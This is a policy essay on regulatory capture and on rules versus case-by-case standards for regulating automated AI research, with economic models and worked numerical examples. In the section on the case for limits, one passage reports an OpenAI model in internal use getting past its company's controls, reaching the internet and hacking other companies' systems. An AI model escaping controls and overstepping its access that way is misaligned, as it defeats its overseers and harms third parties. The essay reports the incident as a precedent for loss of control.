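# Regulatory capture and case-by-case standards for automated AI research

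## Automated AI research and the choice between fixed rules and case-by-case standards

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, train and test AI systems. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, already automate some of this work, and several aim for full automation, in which AI systems run the whole process. Governments are considering whether and how to limit automated AI research. They could set a fixed limit in advance, like a speed limit. Or they could give a regulator a general test, such as whether a training run (the long computation that produces a model) is "adequately safe", and let officials judge each case. The worry about the second approach is regulatory capture, in which an industry repeatedly and deliberately turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Labs know far more about their systems than officials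 do, and a general test gives them many chances to use that knowledge to their advantage.

AI research is being automated quickly. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on a set of mostly software tasks. In August, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and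 colleagues, 2026) had given a doubling time of roughly seven months, based on METR's January data.

It is less clear whether any of this has made AI as a whole improve faster. Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cite Anthropic's own benchmarking, which suggests faster progress since its Mythos models, and benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI, which showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Even full automation might only maintain the present pace if computing power runs short or research effort brings diminishing returns.

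The case for limits rests on what could happen if the pace does jump. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. The dangers Fist and colleagues take most seriously are that models could gain the ability to help with biological attacks before defences are ready, that labs could lose the ability to monitor and control their models, and that one lab could build up a large private lead. They concede that these risks are hard to evaluate on present evidence. Loss of control has at least a small precedent. An OpenAI model in internal use got past the company's controls, reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. The case against limits is that a slowdown might delay benefits such as new medicines.

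### Rules, standards and their costs

In legal theory, a rule is a command whose content the lawmaker fixes before anyone acts, while a standard is a general command whose content an official decides case by case. For automated AI research, a rule might be "no training run without a human approving each experiment", and a standard might be "no training run that is not adequately safe". An inspector could check compliance with the rule from a lab's logs. To apply the standard, someone has to decide which dangers count, how likely they are allowed to be, what evidence would show that a run is within that limit, and which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

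*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) treats the choice as a question of cost. Rules usually cost more to create, because the lawmaker has to work out their content in advance. Standards cost more to apply, because everyone subject to them must work out what they require, and an adjudicator must do so again when a case arrives. The cost of drafting is incurred once and the cost of applying the law recurs, so the choice depends largely on the number of cases. If, hypothetically, a rule costs $20 million more to write than a standard and saves $500,000 each time someone applies it, the rule breaks even at forty cases. If the technology changes so quickly that the rule needs rewriting every two years, it has to reach forty cases within two years. Five labs that each did three very large training runs a year would produce only thirty in that time, so the standard would cost less.

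Kaplow's second consideration favors rules. People are more likely to do what a law requires if they can easily find out what that is, so conduct tends to follow rules more closely than standards. This is a benefit only if the rule requires the right thing. Kaplow's analysis concerns standards that get their content after someone has acted, as when a court decides whether a driver was careless. A licensing official would decide before the training run began, but would still judge each application separately and after the legislature had passed the law, which is what matters here.

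*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, a 1983 article by Diver, is about getting a rule's content right and uses the retirement of airline pilots as its running example. A regulator could ground every pilot at sixty. It could ground any pilot who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident". Or it could publish tables that combine age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and many other factors, and ground any pilot who falls in the wrong cell. Everyone understands the first rule, but it retires healthy pilots and may leave some dangerous ones flying. The second stays close to the regulator's purpose, but different officials will read it differently. The tables might sort pilots well, but they would take a lot of time and effort to use. Diver calls the qualities involved transparency (words with one settled meaning), congruence (results that match the purpose) and accessibility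 (ease of use), and argues that a drafter who gets more of one generally has to give up some of another.

He also explained why licensing tests tend to be vaguer than prohibitions. Granting a licence requires a prediction about future conduct, often about something large and complicated, and simple criteria are poor predictors of such things. This applies to training a frontier model, so a legislature that chose to license training runs would be inclined to set vague tests.

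Rules and standards sit on a scale with no clean break between them. A legislature that starts with a standard such as "adequately safe" can add a list of factors, though Diver thought such lists add little unless someone specifies what the factors mean and how much each weighs. The regulator can then publish the tests it will run, and later a pass mark. If the pass mark is binding and has no exceptions, the standard has become a rule. A rule can become a standard just as easily. A requirement that a human approve each experiment needs interpretation when an AI system launches ten thousand variations of one experiment overnight and an employee approves the batch with a click. Somebody has to decide whether that was one experiment and whether the click was approval.

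### What the law leaves open

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the American laws that come closest to regulating automated AI research. Both cover catastrophic risks from a lab's internal use of its models, which is where this research happens, but neither limits the research.

SB 53 requires each large lab to write, publish and comply with its own rules, called a "frontier AI framework", according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) reports that the framework describes how the lab "approaches" a list of topics. The lab must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the lab specifies. An earlier draft was stricter and included yearly third-party audits, starting in 2030, of whether labs follow their own protocols, according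 to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law has no such audits. Late changes also made the internal-use summaries confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to another California Legislature analysis.

New York came closer to a true standard. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred a lab from deploying a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. In Diver's terms, she was objecting to low transparency. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible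 AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the earlier article with one centred on disclosure and reporting, closer to California's, rather than putting a number on unreasonable risk. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes, so more exact duties could still follow.

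Both laws therefore leave most of the discretion to the labs. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay from early 2026, defends this discretion on the ground that nobody yet knows what the right safeguards are, but objects that nobody checks whether labs keep to their frameworks. (Its author advises organisations that work on AI verification and insurance, and holds a small stake in one of them.) The essay gives the example of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Within a day, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that the company had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53. The framework was ambiguous, no trusted body existed to interpret it, and the two sides argued about it online.

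The state laws also don't require any disclosure specific to automated AI research. Fist and colleagues point out that neither would have obliged OpenAI to reveal the hacking incident. At the federal level, the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Bills before Congress range from incident reporting to an outright ban on self-improving AI. One bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require reports on internal models able to "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The word "materially" makes part of this requirement a case-by-case standard.

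### Where pacing would need judgment

Fist and colleagues propose a conditional form of "pacing" that falls midway between fixed rules and case-by-case standards. Government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a lab's research crossed a threshold, government would encourage the lab to move computing power and staff to safety research, to society's defences against AI misuse, or to getting existing AI into wider use. CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI (CAISI at the time of the proposal), would draft the guidelines after taking public input from the labs, chip companies and outside evaluators. Fist and colleagues do not argue that the guidelines should be applied now.

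On its face this is a system of tripwires, and some of the sample thresholds are fairly definite. One would be crossed if an AI system developed an efficient method for breaking a major, widely deployed encryption system. Another would be crossed if a misalignment incident, or a series of them, caused more than a set amount of harm in a given period. Fist and colleagues offer these only as illustrations, and even the definite ones would require officials to judge what counts as efficient and which harms to attribute to misalignment.

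Officials would use far more judgment after the tripwire is crossed. A breach would trigger "consideration" of a shift in resources, so they would still decide whether to ask for one. They would also decide how much computing power should move and where, while preserving the labs' commercial viability, which would require weighing safety against the labs' finances. The guidelines would also cover the required level of human oversight and the "preferred" safety techniques, but no one would have to follow them to the letter. The number would thus serve as a rule for when officials start considering a shift, and a standard would govern what they decide.

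Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a more case-by-case approach, which they call approval regulation. A lab would have to demonstrate safety to a government agency before it could train a model, release its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or sell access to it. They base the scheme on drug approval, aircraft certification and nuclear licensing. They think it could survive in court, but they doubt that administrative procedure can keep up with AI. Slow procedure is a problem for fixed rules too, because if an agency takes years to write a threshold, labs may have moved on to different technology by the time it is published.

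### The argument, and its first premise

Diver had already observed that vague standards can benefit an industry. He wrote that American television licensing had resisted clarification for thirty years, and he found it plausible that established broadcasters preferred it that way because opaque criteria kept challengers out. The argument about AI labs concerns a different result, in which the regulator goes easy on the whole industry.

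1. A standard leaves the decisive questions to judgment in each case.
2. The regulator depends on the labs for the facts and skill that this judgment needs.
3. That dependence lets the labs repeatedly move decisions away from the public interest.
4. A fixed rule would leave less room for this.

Officials can bind themselves, so the first premise isn't quite true by definition. Diver observed that if everyone in aviation came to read "unreasonable risk" as "older than sixty", the vague wording would be as transparent as the exact wording. Something close to this happened with the actual retirement rule. Congress had allowed the Federal Aviation Administration to grant exemptions under an open-ended standard, "in the public interest", but the agency applied a flat rule. By Diver's account, it promptly refused every pilot's petition without a hearing, and the courts upheld it each time.

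National banks show the opposite. The Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who licenses them, worked under an 1864 statute that gave almost no guidance on whom to admit. For years the office's published policy was a list of five factors, including the bank's capital, its earning prospects and the needs of the community. Comptrollers gave little or no explanation for their decisions, so no precedent developed. They approved 18% of applications in 1965, 66% in 1973, 45% in 1977 and 88% in 1980. Part of that swing must reflect the economy and the quality of the applicants, but part was due to policy. The shift towards easier entry was well under way before the Comptroller announced it in 1980. Senate Banking Committee staff found that the office's reviewers often disagreed with one another, and wrote of "charges of favoritism". Diver still thought the vague test reasonable, because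 the risk that a new bank fails depends on local conditions that no formula had captured.

The premise is therefore true of standards that officials leave open, and whether they leave them open depends as much on their habits as on the statute. Setting a fixed rule also takes judgment. When the aviation agency set the retirement age for airline pilots at sixty in 1959, it admitted that the medical data did not support any particular age, but it made the choice once, for every pilot. A threshold for AI research would, for now, also be a choice that the evidence does not settle.

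Fist and colleagues report that the government and the AI labs currently have no agreed guidelines for managing the risks of a sudden jump in capabilities. An official told to apply the standard "adequately safe" would therefore have no settled meaning to rely on. Published decisions with reasons could establish one over time if the technology changed slowly enough for old decisions to be relevant to new cases.

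## What counts as regulatory capture

An official applying the standard "adequately safe" might side with a lab because the lab hinted at a future job, overwhelmed the agency with paperwork, or was right. Critics tend to call any of these regulatory capture. Deciding whether case-by-case standards are especially open to capture requires a narrower definition.

The idea goes back at least to 1892, when Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. The commission satisfied the public's wish for supervision, he wrote, and the older it got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". The political scientists who first studied capture used his letter as core evidence. In a 1952 article, Samuel Huntington wrote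 that the commission suffered from "marasmus", a wasting disease. In 1955 Marver Bernstein described a life cycle for independent commissions, summarised in *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss 2012). A new agency starts with energy and a coalition of supporters. The coalition dissolves, the energy fades, and the agency begins to defer to the industry until it sees the industry's interests as its own.

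Bernstein described agencies that started well and decayed. In 1971, the economist George Stigler went further, arguing that industries acquire regulation in the first place and that it works mainly for their benefit. His classic examples, weight limits for trucks and licences for occupations, came mostly from state legislatures.

The evidence for these ideas was weaker than their influence suggests. Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that Olney's letter was a prediction and does not show how the commission later behaved. Stigler advised researchers to infer a law's purpose from who gained by it, but the economist Roger Noll warned that every regulation redistributes income, so researchers who look for winners will nearly always find some.

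### Three tests

Carpenter and Moss define capture as a consistent or repeated shift of regulation, as written or as applied, away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture under this definition has to give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry. They also have to show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

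Neither a motive nor a benefit is enough to prove capture. An industry can benefit from regulation because an agency made a mistake, or because a rule that serves the public also suits the industry. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some real capture, but they think mistaken claims of capture are currently far more common.

Carpenter and Moss think the American case that comes closest to meeting the standard for capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business. At a Senate hearing in 1975, Donald Baker, a Justice Department official, blamed the board's discretion. He said regulatory agencies in general had received broad discretion and had mostly used it in favour of the people they were supposed to regulate. The argument about AI labs is much the same. Yet even in the airline case, Carpenter and Moss find it hard to prove the industry's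 intent and action.

The public-interest test is hard to meet as well. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) looked at American bank regulators that had spent most of the two decades before the crisis that began in 2007 giving the financial industry what it wanted, but he would not say without qualification that the industry had captured them. The test is whether their policies were against the public interest given what could be known at the time, and a later disaster does not prove that they were, because a sensible gamble can go wrong. There were also plausible arguments for deregulation. Agencies' failure to enforce their own rules is among the conduct he finds hardest to defend. For example, one regulator let the bank IndyMac backdate capital injections, which made the bank look sounder than it was and spared it further restrictions.

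The same difference would arise with AI. If the law forbids training runs unless a human has approved each experiment, and the regulator keeps granting exemptions, anyone with access to the records can count them. If the law forbids runs that are not "adequately safe", the regulator can defend each lenient decision as a judgement call, and anyone alleging capture must first say what "adequately safe" should have meant. A standard therefore makes capture harder to detect, whether or not it makes capture more common.

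Shapiro, in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, separates contested policy choices from abject failures, such as the oversight of BP before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, where the companies had considerable influence over the agency that regulated drilling. The agency's staff had accepted gifts and attended industry parties, but Reiss cites a rival explanation from Christopher Carrigan, whose research traces many of the agency's problems to the conflicting jobs the government had given it.

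### Degrees and directions

Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose regulating large training runs would prevent $10 billion of expected harm a year and cost $3 billion, for a net benefit of $7 billion. If the labs get the regulator to approve the riskier runs, so that it prevents only $4 billion of harm at the same cost, the net benefit falls to $1 billion. This capture is weak, because the public is still better off than with no regulation. If the regulator prevents only $2 billion of harm, the capture is strong, because the public is $1 billion a year worse off than with no regulation.

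Carpenter and Moss also call capture strong when the public would be better off replacing the agency and its policy entirely. This blurs the line between weak and strong capture a little. In the $1 billion case, a new agency might recover most of the lost $6 billion, so the same regulator could count as weakly captured compared with no regulation and strongly captured compared with a replacement. The choice of comparison affects what to do next. Stigler's followers tended to go straight from finding capture to calling for deregulation, but where the industry wanted weaker regulation, abolishing it would give the industry even more of what it wanted.

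Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for capture that weakens regulation. A captured regulator may soften its rules, fail to enforce them, or use its powers to block stricter rules. Their example is two federal banking agencies, one of them the Comptroller of the Currency, that ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks they supervised. Huntington, Bernstein and Stigler worried mainly about the opposite, anticompetitive capture, in which established firms use regulation to keep out challengers. Carpenter and Moss think most alarm in recent decades has concerned corrosive capture, which is also the main worry about a regulator of automated AI research. They expect some weak capture to be fairly common. The agencies examined in their book, from the Food and Drug Administration to the Department of Transportation, were all far from completely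 captured.

### Money, outlook and information

Traditional theories assume that officials respond to material rewards. A firm can support legislators who then pressure the agency, or it can offer the agency's staff better-paid jobs. The evidence that this works is mixed at best. Reiss reports that Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite studied the regulation of Australian nursing homes and found only weak effects from officials moving between government and industry. In *Corralling Capture*, an essay based on a 2012 talk, Engstrom doubts that there is any good evidence of material capture. He notes that concentrated industries often lose, sometimes spectacularly.

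Kwak argues that the movement of staff also matters because officials more readily accept the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. He calls this kind of influence cultural capture. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so an official meeting a lobbyist was often meeting a former regulator whose career they might later follow. Kwak also describes a bank executive who, in 2010, introduced himself to a visitor he took for a consumer-protection official. The visitor, who worked for the bank's main regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Experiments support the underlying psychology. In one, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than members of others.

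Companies can also capture an agency through the information they send it, even when officials are determined to resist. US agencies must consider every comment they receive on a proposed rule, and the law sets no limit on how long or technical a comment may be. Wagner (2010) argues in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* that a well-funded company can send in letters, memoranda, data and petitions, backed by the threat of a lawsuit, until public-interest groups no longer have the resources to read it all. When those groups drop out, the agency receives only one side's material. Wagner's main examples are pollution rules. In licensing, outside groups often have less opportunity to take part, so a lab's submissions might go unopposed from the start.

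Bribes and job offers easily fit the definition of capture because someone in the industry has to decide to make them. The other channels fit less well, because officials can absorb an industry's outlook without anyone planning it, and Wagner says that information capture can happen inadvertently when companies are just being thorough. Carpenter and Moss count a shift in outlook as capture only if firms deliberately set out to produce it for their own benefit and the public loses by it. Kwak agrees that cultural capture is not always capture in this strict sense and says that in most cases nobody could prove that it decided the outcome. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) fully concedes this problem of proof, since regulatory decisions have too many causes and data on, say, which officials' children go to school with lobbyists' children are hard to find.

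In AI, much harmful influence is therefore not capture. A regulator might approve an unsafe run because its staff admire the lab's engineers, or because nobody in the agency understood part of a very long application. The public faces the same risk either way, but if the lab never meant to mislead or overwhelm anyone, the agency's problem is a lack of skill and staff.

Engstrom complains that talk of capture regularly ignores such distinctions. He says cultural capture starts to look like the marketplace of ideas, where some arguments win and others lose, and supporters of almost any policy can claim to serve the public. He still sees a risk of capture, but would worry more about small decisions in individual cases, including decisions not to enforce, than about rulemaking, which is comparatively public, with notice, comments and oversight by Congress. His example is the Justice Department's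 choice of which whistleblower fraud suits to join. There were more than 600 such suits in 2011, and until he built the first large dataset of them, not even Congress had an overview of the department's choices. This is evidence that the decisions were obscure, not that the department was captured, but a regulator that licensed training runs one at a time would make the same kind of decision.

### What experts on AI policy reported

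For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024 about how the AI industry influences American AI policy. They showed the experts a list of ways industries exert influence and asked which mattered most at the time. Agenda-setting came up as important in 15 interviews, advocacy (which includes lobbying and private meetings) in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control over what companies reveal in 9. The status of technical experts and executives came up as important in 7, as did influence over the media. Only four experts named donations and gifts, and only one discussed information overload.

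Agenda-setting means shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Interviewees said companies do this by arguing that regulation risks losing a race with China, or by publishing voluntary commitments that become the starting point for law. Companies also steer discussion towards engineering details, which a former congressional staffer compared to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.

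Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured US AI policy. The majority feared weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. These are the impressions of a small group that Wei and colleagues did not choose at random, and the counts measure how many experts thought a channel important, not how well it works. There was also no regulation of general-purpose AI in force to capture. The ranking may not carry over to licensing, because lobbying over a bill is different from persuading an official to approve a particular training run. Control of information would probably rank higher in licensing, since an official can't sensibly license a run without knowing how the model performed in its tests, while a legislator can vote on a bill without that knowledge.

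Laws passed since then look more like what these experts feared than like Stigler's theory. One interviewee worried that the labs' voluntary safety policies would set the agenda for regulation, and SB 53 lets labs write their own frameworks. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both ended up weaker than their earlier drafts. To call that capture, a critic would still have to argue that the stricter drafts served the public better and show that the labs' efforts caused the changes. Someone with no stake in the industry could share Governor Hochul's objection to vague duties.

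### The defence of close contact

Reiss argues that calling a close relationship between regulators and companies "capture" condemns it before anyone has looked at its results. Companies have information that nobody else has, and they are more willing to share it with a friendly regulator. Voluntary compliance costs less than enforcement, and companies can warn officials about side effects the officials have missed.

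Reiss's best example comes from aviation. Since 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has waived sanctions for airlines and their staff when they report safety problems, and in 2001 it promised in a regulation not to use the reports for punishment or release them to outsiders. One scholar estimated that the programmes had produced about 900,000 reports. Reiss thinks the programmes may well have made flying safer, even if a cynic could call them an amnesty for the airlines. She admits that she cannot separate their effect from the other causes of falling accident rates.

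But closeness to industry has also weakened the FAA's enforcement. In 2007, many Southwest Airlines planes were in breach of an FAA safety directive, and some had fatigue cracks. Agency staff who were close to the airline's management had let the planes fly and had even warned Southwest of coming inspections. Southwest's treatment depended on a relationship between its managers and a particular inspector, whereas the waiver was a published policy with the same terms for every airline. Contact with industry may therefore be less dangerous where officials have little discretion over what to give in return.

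Part of the disagreement is about what "capture" means. Reiss defines it as deliberate influence by the industry, whatever the result, so it can be good. Carpenter and Moss don't count influence that serves the public as capture. But Ian Ayres and Braithwaite identified a real difficulty, which is that the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage capture. They propose giving public-interest groups an equal place in the negotiations. Reiss replies that a group with the money, skill and patience for this will not always exist.

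### Three hard cases

Suppose a lab hides failed tests from a licensing official, who approves the run in good faith. The lab acted deliberately, and the decision went against the public interest. The official had nothing to gain and no sympathy for the lab, but Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture doesn't require either. It does require repetition, so one hidden test wouldn't count, but routinely hiding bad results so that approvals keep coming out wrong would, even if the regulator never noticed. Boeing's deception of the FAA over the 737 MAX also raises the question of whether deceiving a regulator counts as capture. The usual remedies for capture don't suit this kind, however. Bans on gifts and limits on officials' future employment do nothing about concealment, and keeping officials away from the lab could make concealment easier.

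A lab might instead lobby for strict rules that its rivals cannot afford. For example, it might want a security requirement that costs $50 million a year, which it could easily afford but which would ruin a competitor with $100 million in funding. If the requirement prevents the theft of dangerous models and is worth its price, policy has not moved away from the public interest, whatever the lab's motive. But if a $2 million version would protect the models equally well, the other $48 million only keeps rivals out, and a regulator that demands it at the lab's urging has moved towards anticompetitive capture.

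*Virtuous Capture* (Wansley, 2015) proposes using such motives for good ends. Wansley argues that a carbon tax is unlikely to pass against the fossil-fuel industry's opposition, but that a government can subsidise clean-energy firms until they are strong enough to lobby for the tax out of self-interest. By Carpenter and Moss's definition, this would not be capture if the tax is in the public interest. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that AI labs had much use for regulatory barriers. One said that training runs costing a billion dollars already keep competitors out. The other said that labs' products were not yet commercially successful, which is no longer true.

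The last case is an agency that takes its direction from politicians, as CAISSI may from the White House. Whether this is capture depends on what the public interest means. If it is whatever elected majorities repeatedly choose, a president who campaigned on light regulation and then orders an agency to go easy on the labs has served it. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation through elected bodies is less likely to be capture than deregulation by an agency on its own. If the public interest is instead a matter of costs and benefits, the order could well be against it, but it would be capture only if the labs had worked to bring it about. Companies do sometimes benefit from political connections. Engstrom cites a study finding that the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust decisions favoured firms from the districts of legislators on its oversight committees. A president who acts from conviction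 is harder to classify, because the labs may have spent years cultivating that conviction, and proving that they caused it raises the same difficulty as proving cultural capture.

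## How discretion and private knowledge give industry influence

An official can depend on a company for facts and still rule against it, so the argument about AI labs needs a reason why dependence would give a lab influence. The best-known one comes from Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, a 1988 working paper published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1991. Stigler and his followers had treated regulation as a kind of market in which the groups with the most at stake tend to win, but they said little about what an agency does for those groups. In Laffont and Tirole's model, an agency helps a company by withholding information.

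Estache and Wren-Lewis (2010), in *What Anti-Corruption Policy Can Learn from Theories of Sector Regulation*, call this the capture of information. They contrast it with the capture of decisions, in which a company influences whoever has the final say. At an agency that licensed training runs, technical staff might examine each run and senior officials might decide whether to approve it. A lab could then get a run approved by influencing the technical staff alone, even if the senior officials were incorruptible.

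### The Laffont–Tirole model

The model has a company, an agency and a legislature. The company is a monopoly, such as an electricity utility, and only the company knows whether its technology is efficient or inefficient. The legislature covers the company's costs and pays it a fee on top. It can see what the company spent, but if costs are high, it can't tell whether the technology is inefficient or the managers made little effort to save money.

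The company can profit from this ignorance. Suppose, to simplify, that an efficient company can do a job for 80 and an inefficient one for 100. A legislature that needs the job done and can't tell them apart has to offer 100, so an efficient company keeps the extra 20. Economists call this gain an information rent. In Laffont and Tirole's version, it takes the form of saved effort. Let e be the cost-cutting effort that the contract requires of an inefficient company, Δ the cost gap between the two technologies, and ψ(e) the burden of the effort on the managers. An efficient company can reach the same costs with an effort of only e − Δ, so its rent is:

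rent = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δ)

The rent grows with the cost gap. It also grows with effort, e, because each further unit of effort is harder than the last.

The agency investigates the company and sometimes finds proof of what technology the company has. It can show the legislature this proof or pretend to have found nothing, but it can't forge proof. If the company is efficient, the legislature could use the proof to cut the fee and take away the company's whole rent, so the company stands to lose that rent unless the agency hides the proof.

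To buy silence, the company can offer money, future jobs or freedom from public criticism. Such favours usually cost the company more than they are worth to the official. A bribe risks prosecution, and an official would often rather have the price of a lavish dinner than the dinner. If each unit of benefit to the agency costs the company 1 + λ, the most it can afford to offer is its stake divided by 1 + λ. The agency will report honestly if the legislature's reward for proof is at least as large:

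reward ≥ stake ÷ (1 + λ)

For example, if the stake is 20 and λ is 1, the company could offer a benefit worth 10, and the legislature would have to match it.

Laffont and Tirole measure discretion by how sensitive regulatory decisions are to the agency's reports. Unlike the legal meaning of discretion, this measure does not depend on how vague the statute is. A ban on every training run above a certain size would give an agency almost no discretion. A ban on training any model that scores above 70 on a danger test would give the agency considerable discretion if it ran the test, even though the threshold is exact. If the decision would be the same whatever the agency reported, a lab would have no reason to pay for its silence.

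Laffont and Tirole show that the legislature does better to pay the reward and also reduce what an efficient company gains by posing as inefficient than to pay the reward alone. To do this, it demands less cost-cutting from a company that appears inefficient and reimburses more of what the company spends. The agency then needs a smaller reward, but inefficient companies waste more money. At the extreme, the legislature can refuse to let an inefficient company operate. A company would then gain nothing by posing as inefficient, and the agency's report would no longer matter.

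If the legislature sets the right rewards and contracts, nobody pays a bribe. The damage consists of the rewards and the wasteful contracts needed to prevent bribery, and Laffont and Tirole describe actual attempts at capture as only the "tip of the iceberg". In their model, an efficient company even earns less than it would if it couldn't influence the agency, because the legislature has protected itself in advance.

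In the model, influence also depends on how much more a company knows than its regulator. The wider the range of possible costs that outsiders cannot rule out, the larger the company's stake. Laffont and Tirole also find that a group has more power if it gains from the legislature's ignorance, because the agency can do a group a favour only by hiding information. Consumers who want a utility to produce more have no power in the model, since disclosure helps them. People who live near a polluting plant may have some, because a poorly informed legislature orders less production, which benefits them. By the same logic, a lab with a dangerous AI model would have an advantage over the people at risk, even if they were just as well organised, because it would gain from the agency's silence and they would not.

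### A worked example

The condition for honest reporting allows a rough comparison between a fixed rule and discretion. All the numbers are illustrative. Safeguards on a training run cost the lab 60. The run is hazardous with probability 0.3, and a hazardous run without safeguards does harm H, all of it to the public. Safeguards prevent all of it. When a run is hazardous, the agency finds proof half the time.

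Suppose safeguards cost a lab 60 per run. A fixed rule requires them on every run. Under discretion, the agency requires them only when it has proof of a hazard, so a lab with a hazardous run would save 60 if the agency hid the proof. The lab must spend 3 to give the agency a benefit worth 1, so it can offer the agency a benefit worth at most 20. To keep the agency from hiding proof, the legislature must therefore pay it 20 for each hazard it reports.

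The agency finds proof on 15% of runs. Honest discretion therefore costs an average of 12 + 0.15H per run, made up of 9 for safeguards, 3 for rewards and 0.15H for the hazards the agency misses. If the legislature offers the agency a reward of less than 20, the lab can outbid it, and the agency never reports a hazard. Captured discretion then costs 0.3H, the same as no regulation, not counting what the lab spends on favours.

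| Harm from a hazardous run (H) | Fixed rule | Honest discretion | Captured discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 27 | 30 |
| 250 | 60 | 49.5 | 75 |
| 400 | 60 | 72 | 120 |

When H is between 200 and 320, the fixed rule beats captured discretion but loses to honest discretion, so the right choice depends on how likely capture is. When H is 250, for example, the fixed rule is better if the chance of capture is above about 41%. When H is below 200, even captured discretion beats the fixed rule, because safeguards on every run cost too much for the harm they prevent.

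When H is above 320, the fixed rule does better than even an honest agency, because the agency misses half the hazards. Protections against capture would not solve this problem, but better detection would reduce it. If the agency could detect 90% of hazards, honest discretion would do better than the fixed rule until H reached 1,280. For very dangerous runs, an agency's ignorance can therefore be enough to justify a fixed rule.

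In the example, the government could shrink a lab's stake by paying half the cost of safeguards. The lab would then save only 30 by hiding a hazard and could offer only 10, so the legislature could halve the reward. Limits on officials' future jobs would also let the legislature halve the reward if they doubled the cost of doing the agency a favour. A lab might even want such limits, because it spends an average of 9 per run on safeguards under honest discretion but would spend 60 if a distrustful legislature chose the fixed rule.

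The example counts the agency's whole reward as a cost, while Laffont and Tirole count only the economic distortion from the taxes that fund it, because the reward itself is just a transfer from taxpayers to officials. Their accounting would make honest discretion look slightly better.

### Soft capture

The discussion so far has assumed that the agency has either proof or no evidence. Agrell and Gautier (2010), in *A theory of soft capture*, consider evidence whose quality nobody can verify. In their model, a regulator can pay for its own study of a company's costs or pass on a free but less accurate study from the company. The government can see that it has received a study but not how good it is, so it pays the regulator the same for either. When the regulator passes on the company's study, it saves the cost of its own and the company keeps more of its information rent, so both gain without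 a bribe or even an agreement.

Suppose again that 30% of training runs are hazardous, and that the agency's test would classify a run correctly 90% of the time, while the lab's test does so 60% of the time. A "safe" result from the agency's test would reduce the probability of a hazard to under 5%, but the same result from the lab's test would reduce it only to 22%. Officials who assumed the lab's test was as accurate as the agency's would underestimate the risk almost fivefold.

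A government may knowingly let the regulator rely on the company's study. To get the regulator to do its own, better study, the government would have to pay it by results, and pay enough to outweigh both the cost of the study and any bribe from the company. Agrell and Gautier find that the government should accept the company's study if it is reasonably accurate and not much worse than the regulator's. The regulator still needs expertise, because the company volunteers information only to head off a better investigation and would send nothing to a regulator that couldn't investigate. A company that can choose the accuracy of its study makes it just accurate enough to avoid the tougher scrutiny, so a more capable regulator gets better information even if it never does a study of its own.

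Agrell and Gautier give two real cases in which regulators relied heavily on industry material. When the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration regulated vinyl chloride in 1974, it used an estimate from industry consultants that compliance would cost $1 billion. The actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million. In 2001, Sweden's electricity regulator endorsed service-quality rules that the industry association had written. When parliament later pressed for independent rules, the regulator's proposal drew on the structure and payment amounts of the industry's version. Both cases are consistent with soft capture but don't prove it, because companies can overestimate costs in good faith and a regulator may borrow an industry text because it is sensible.

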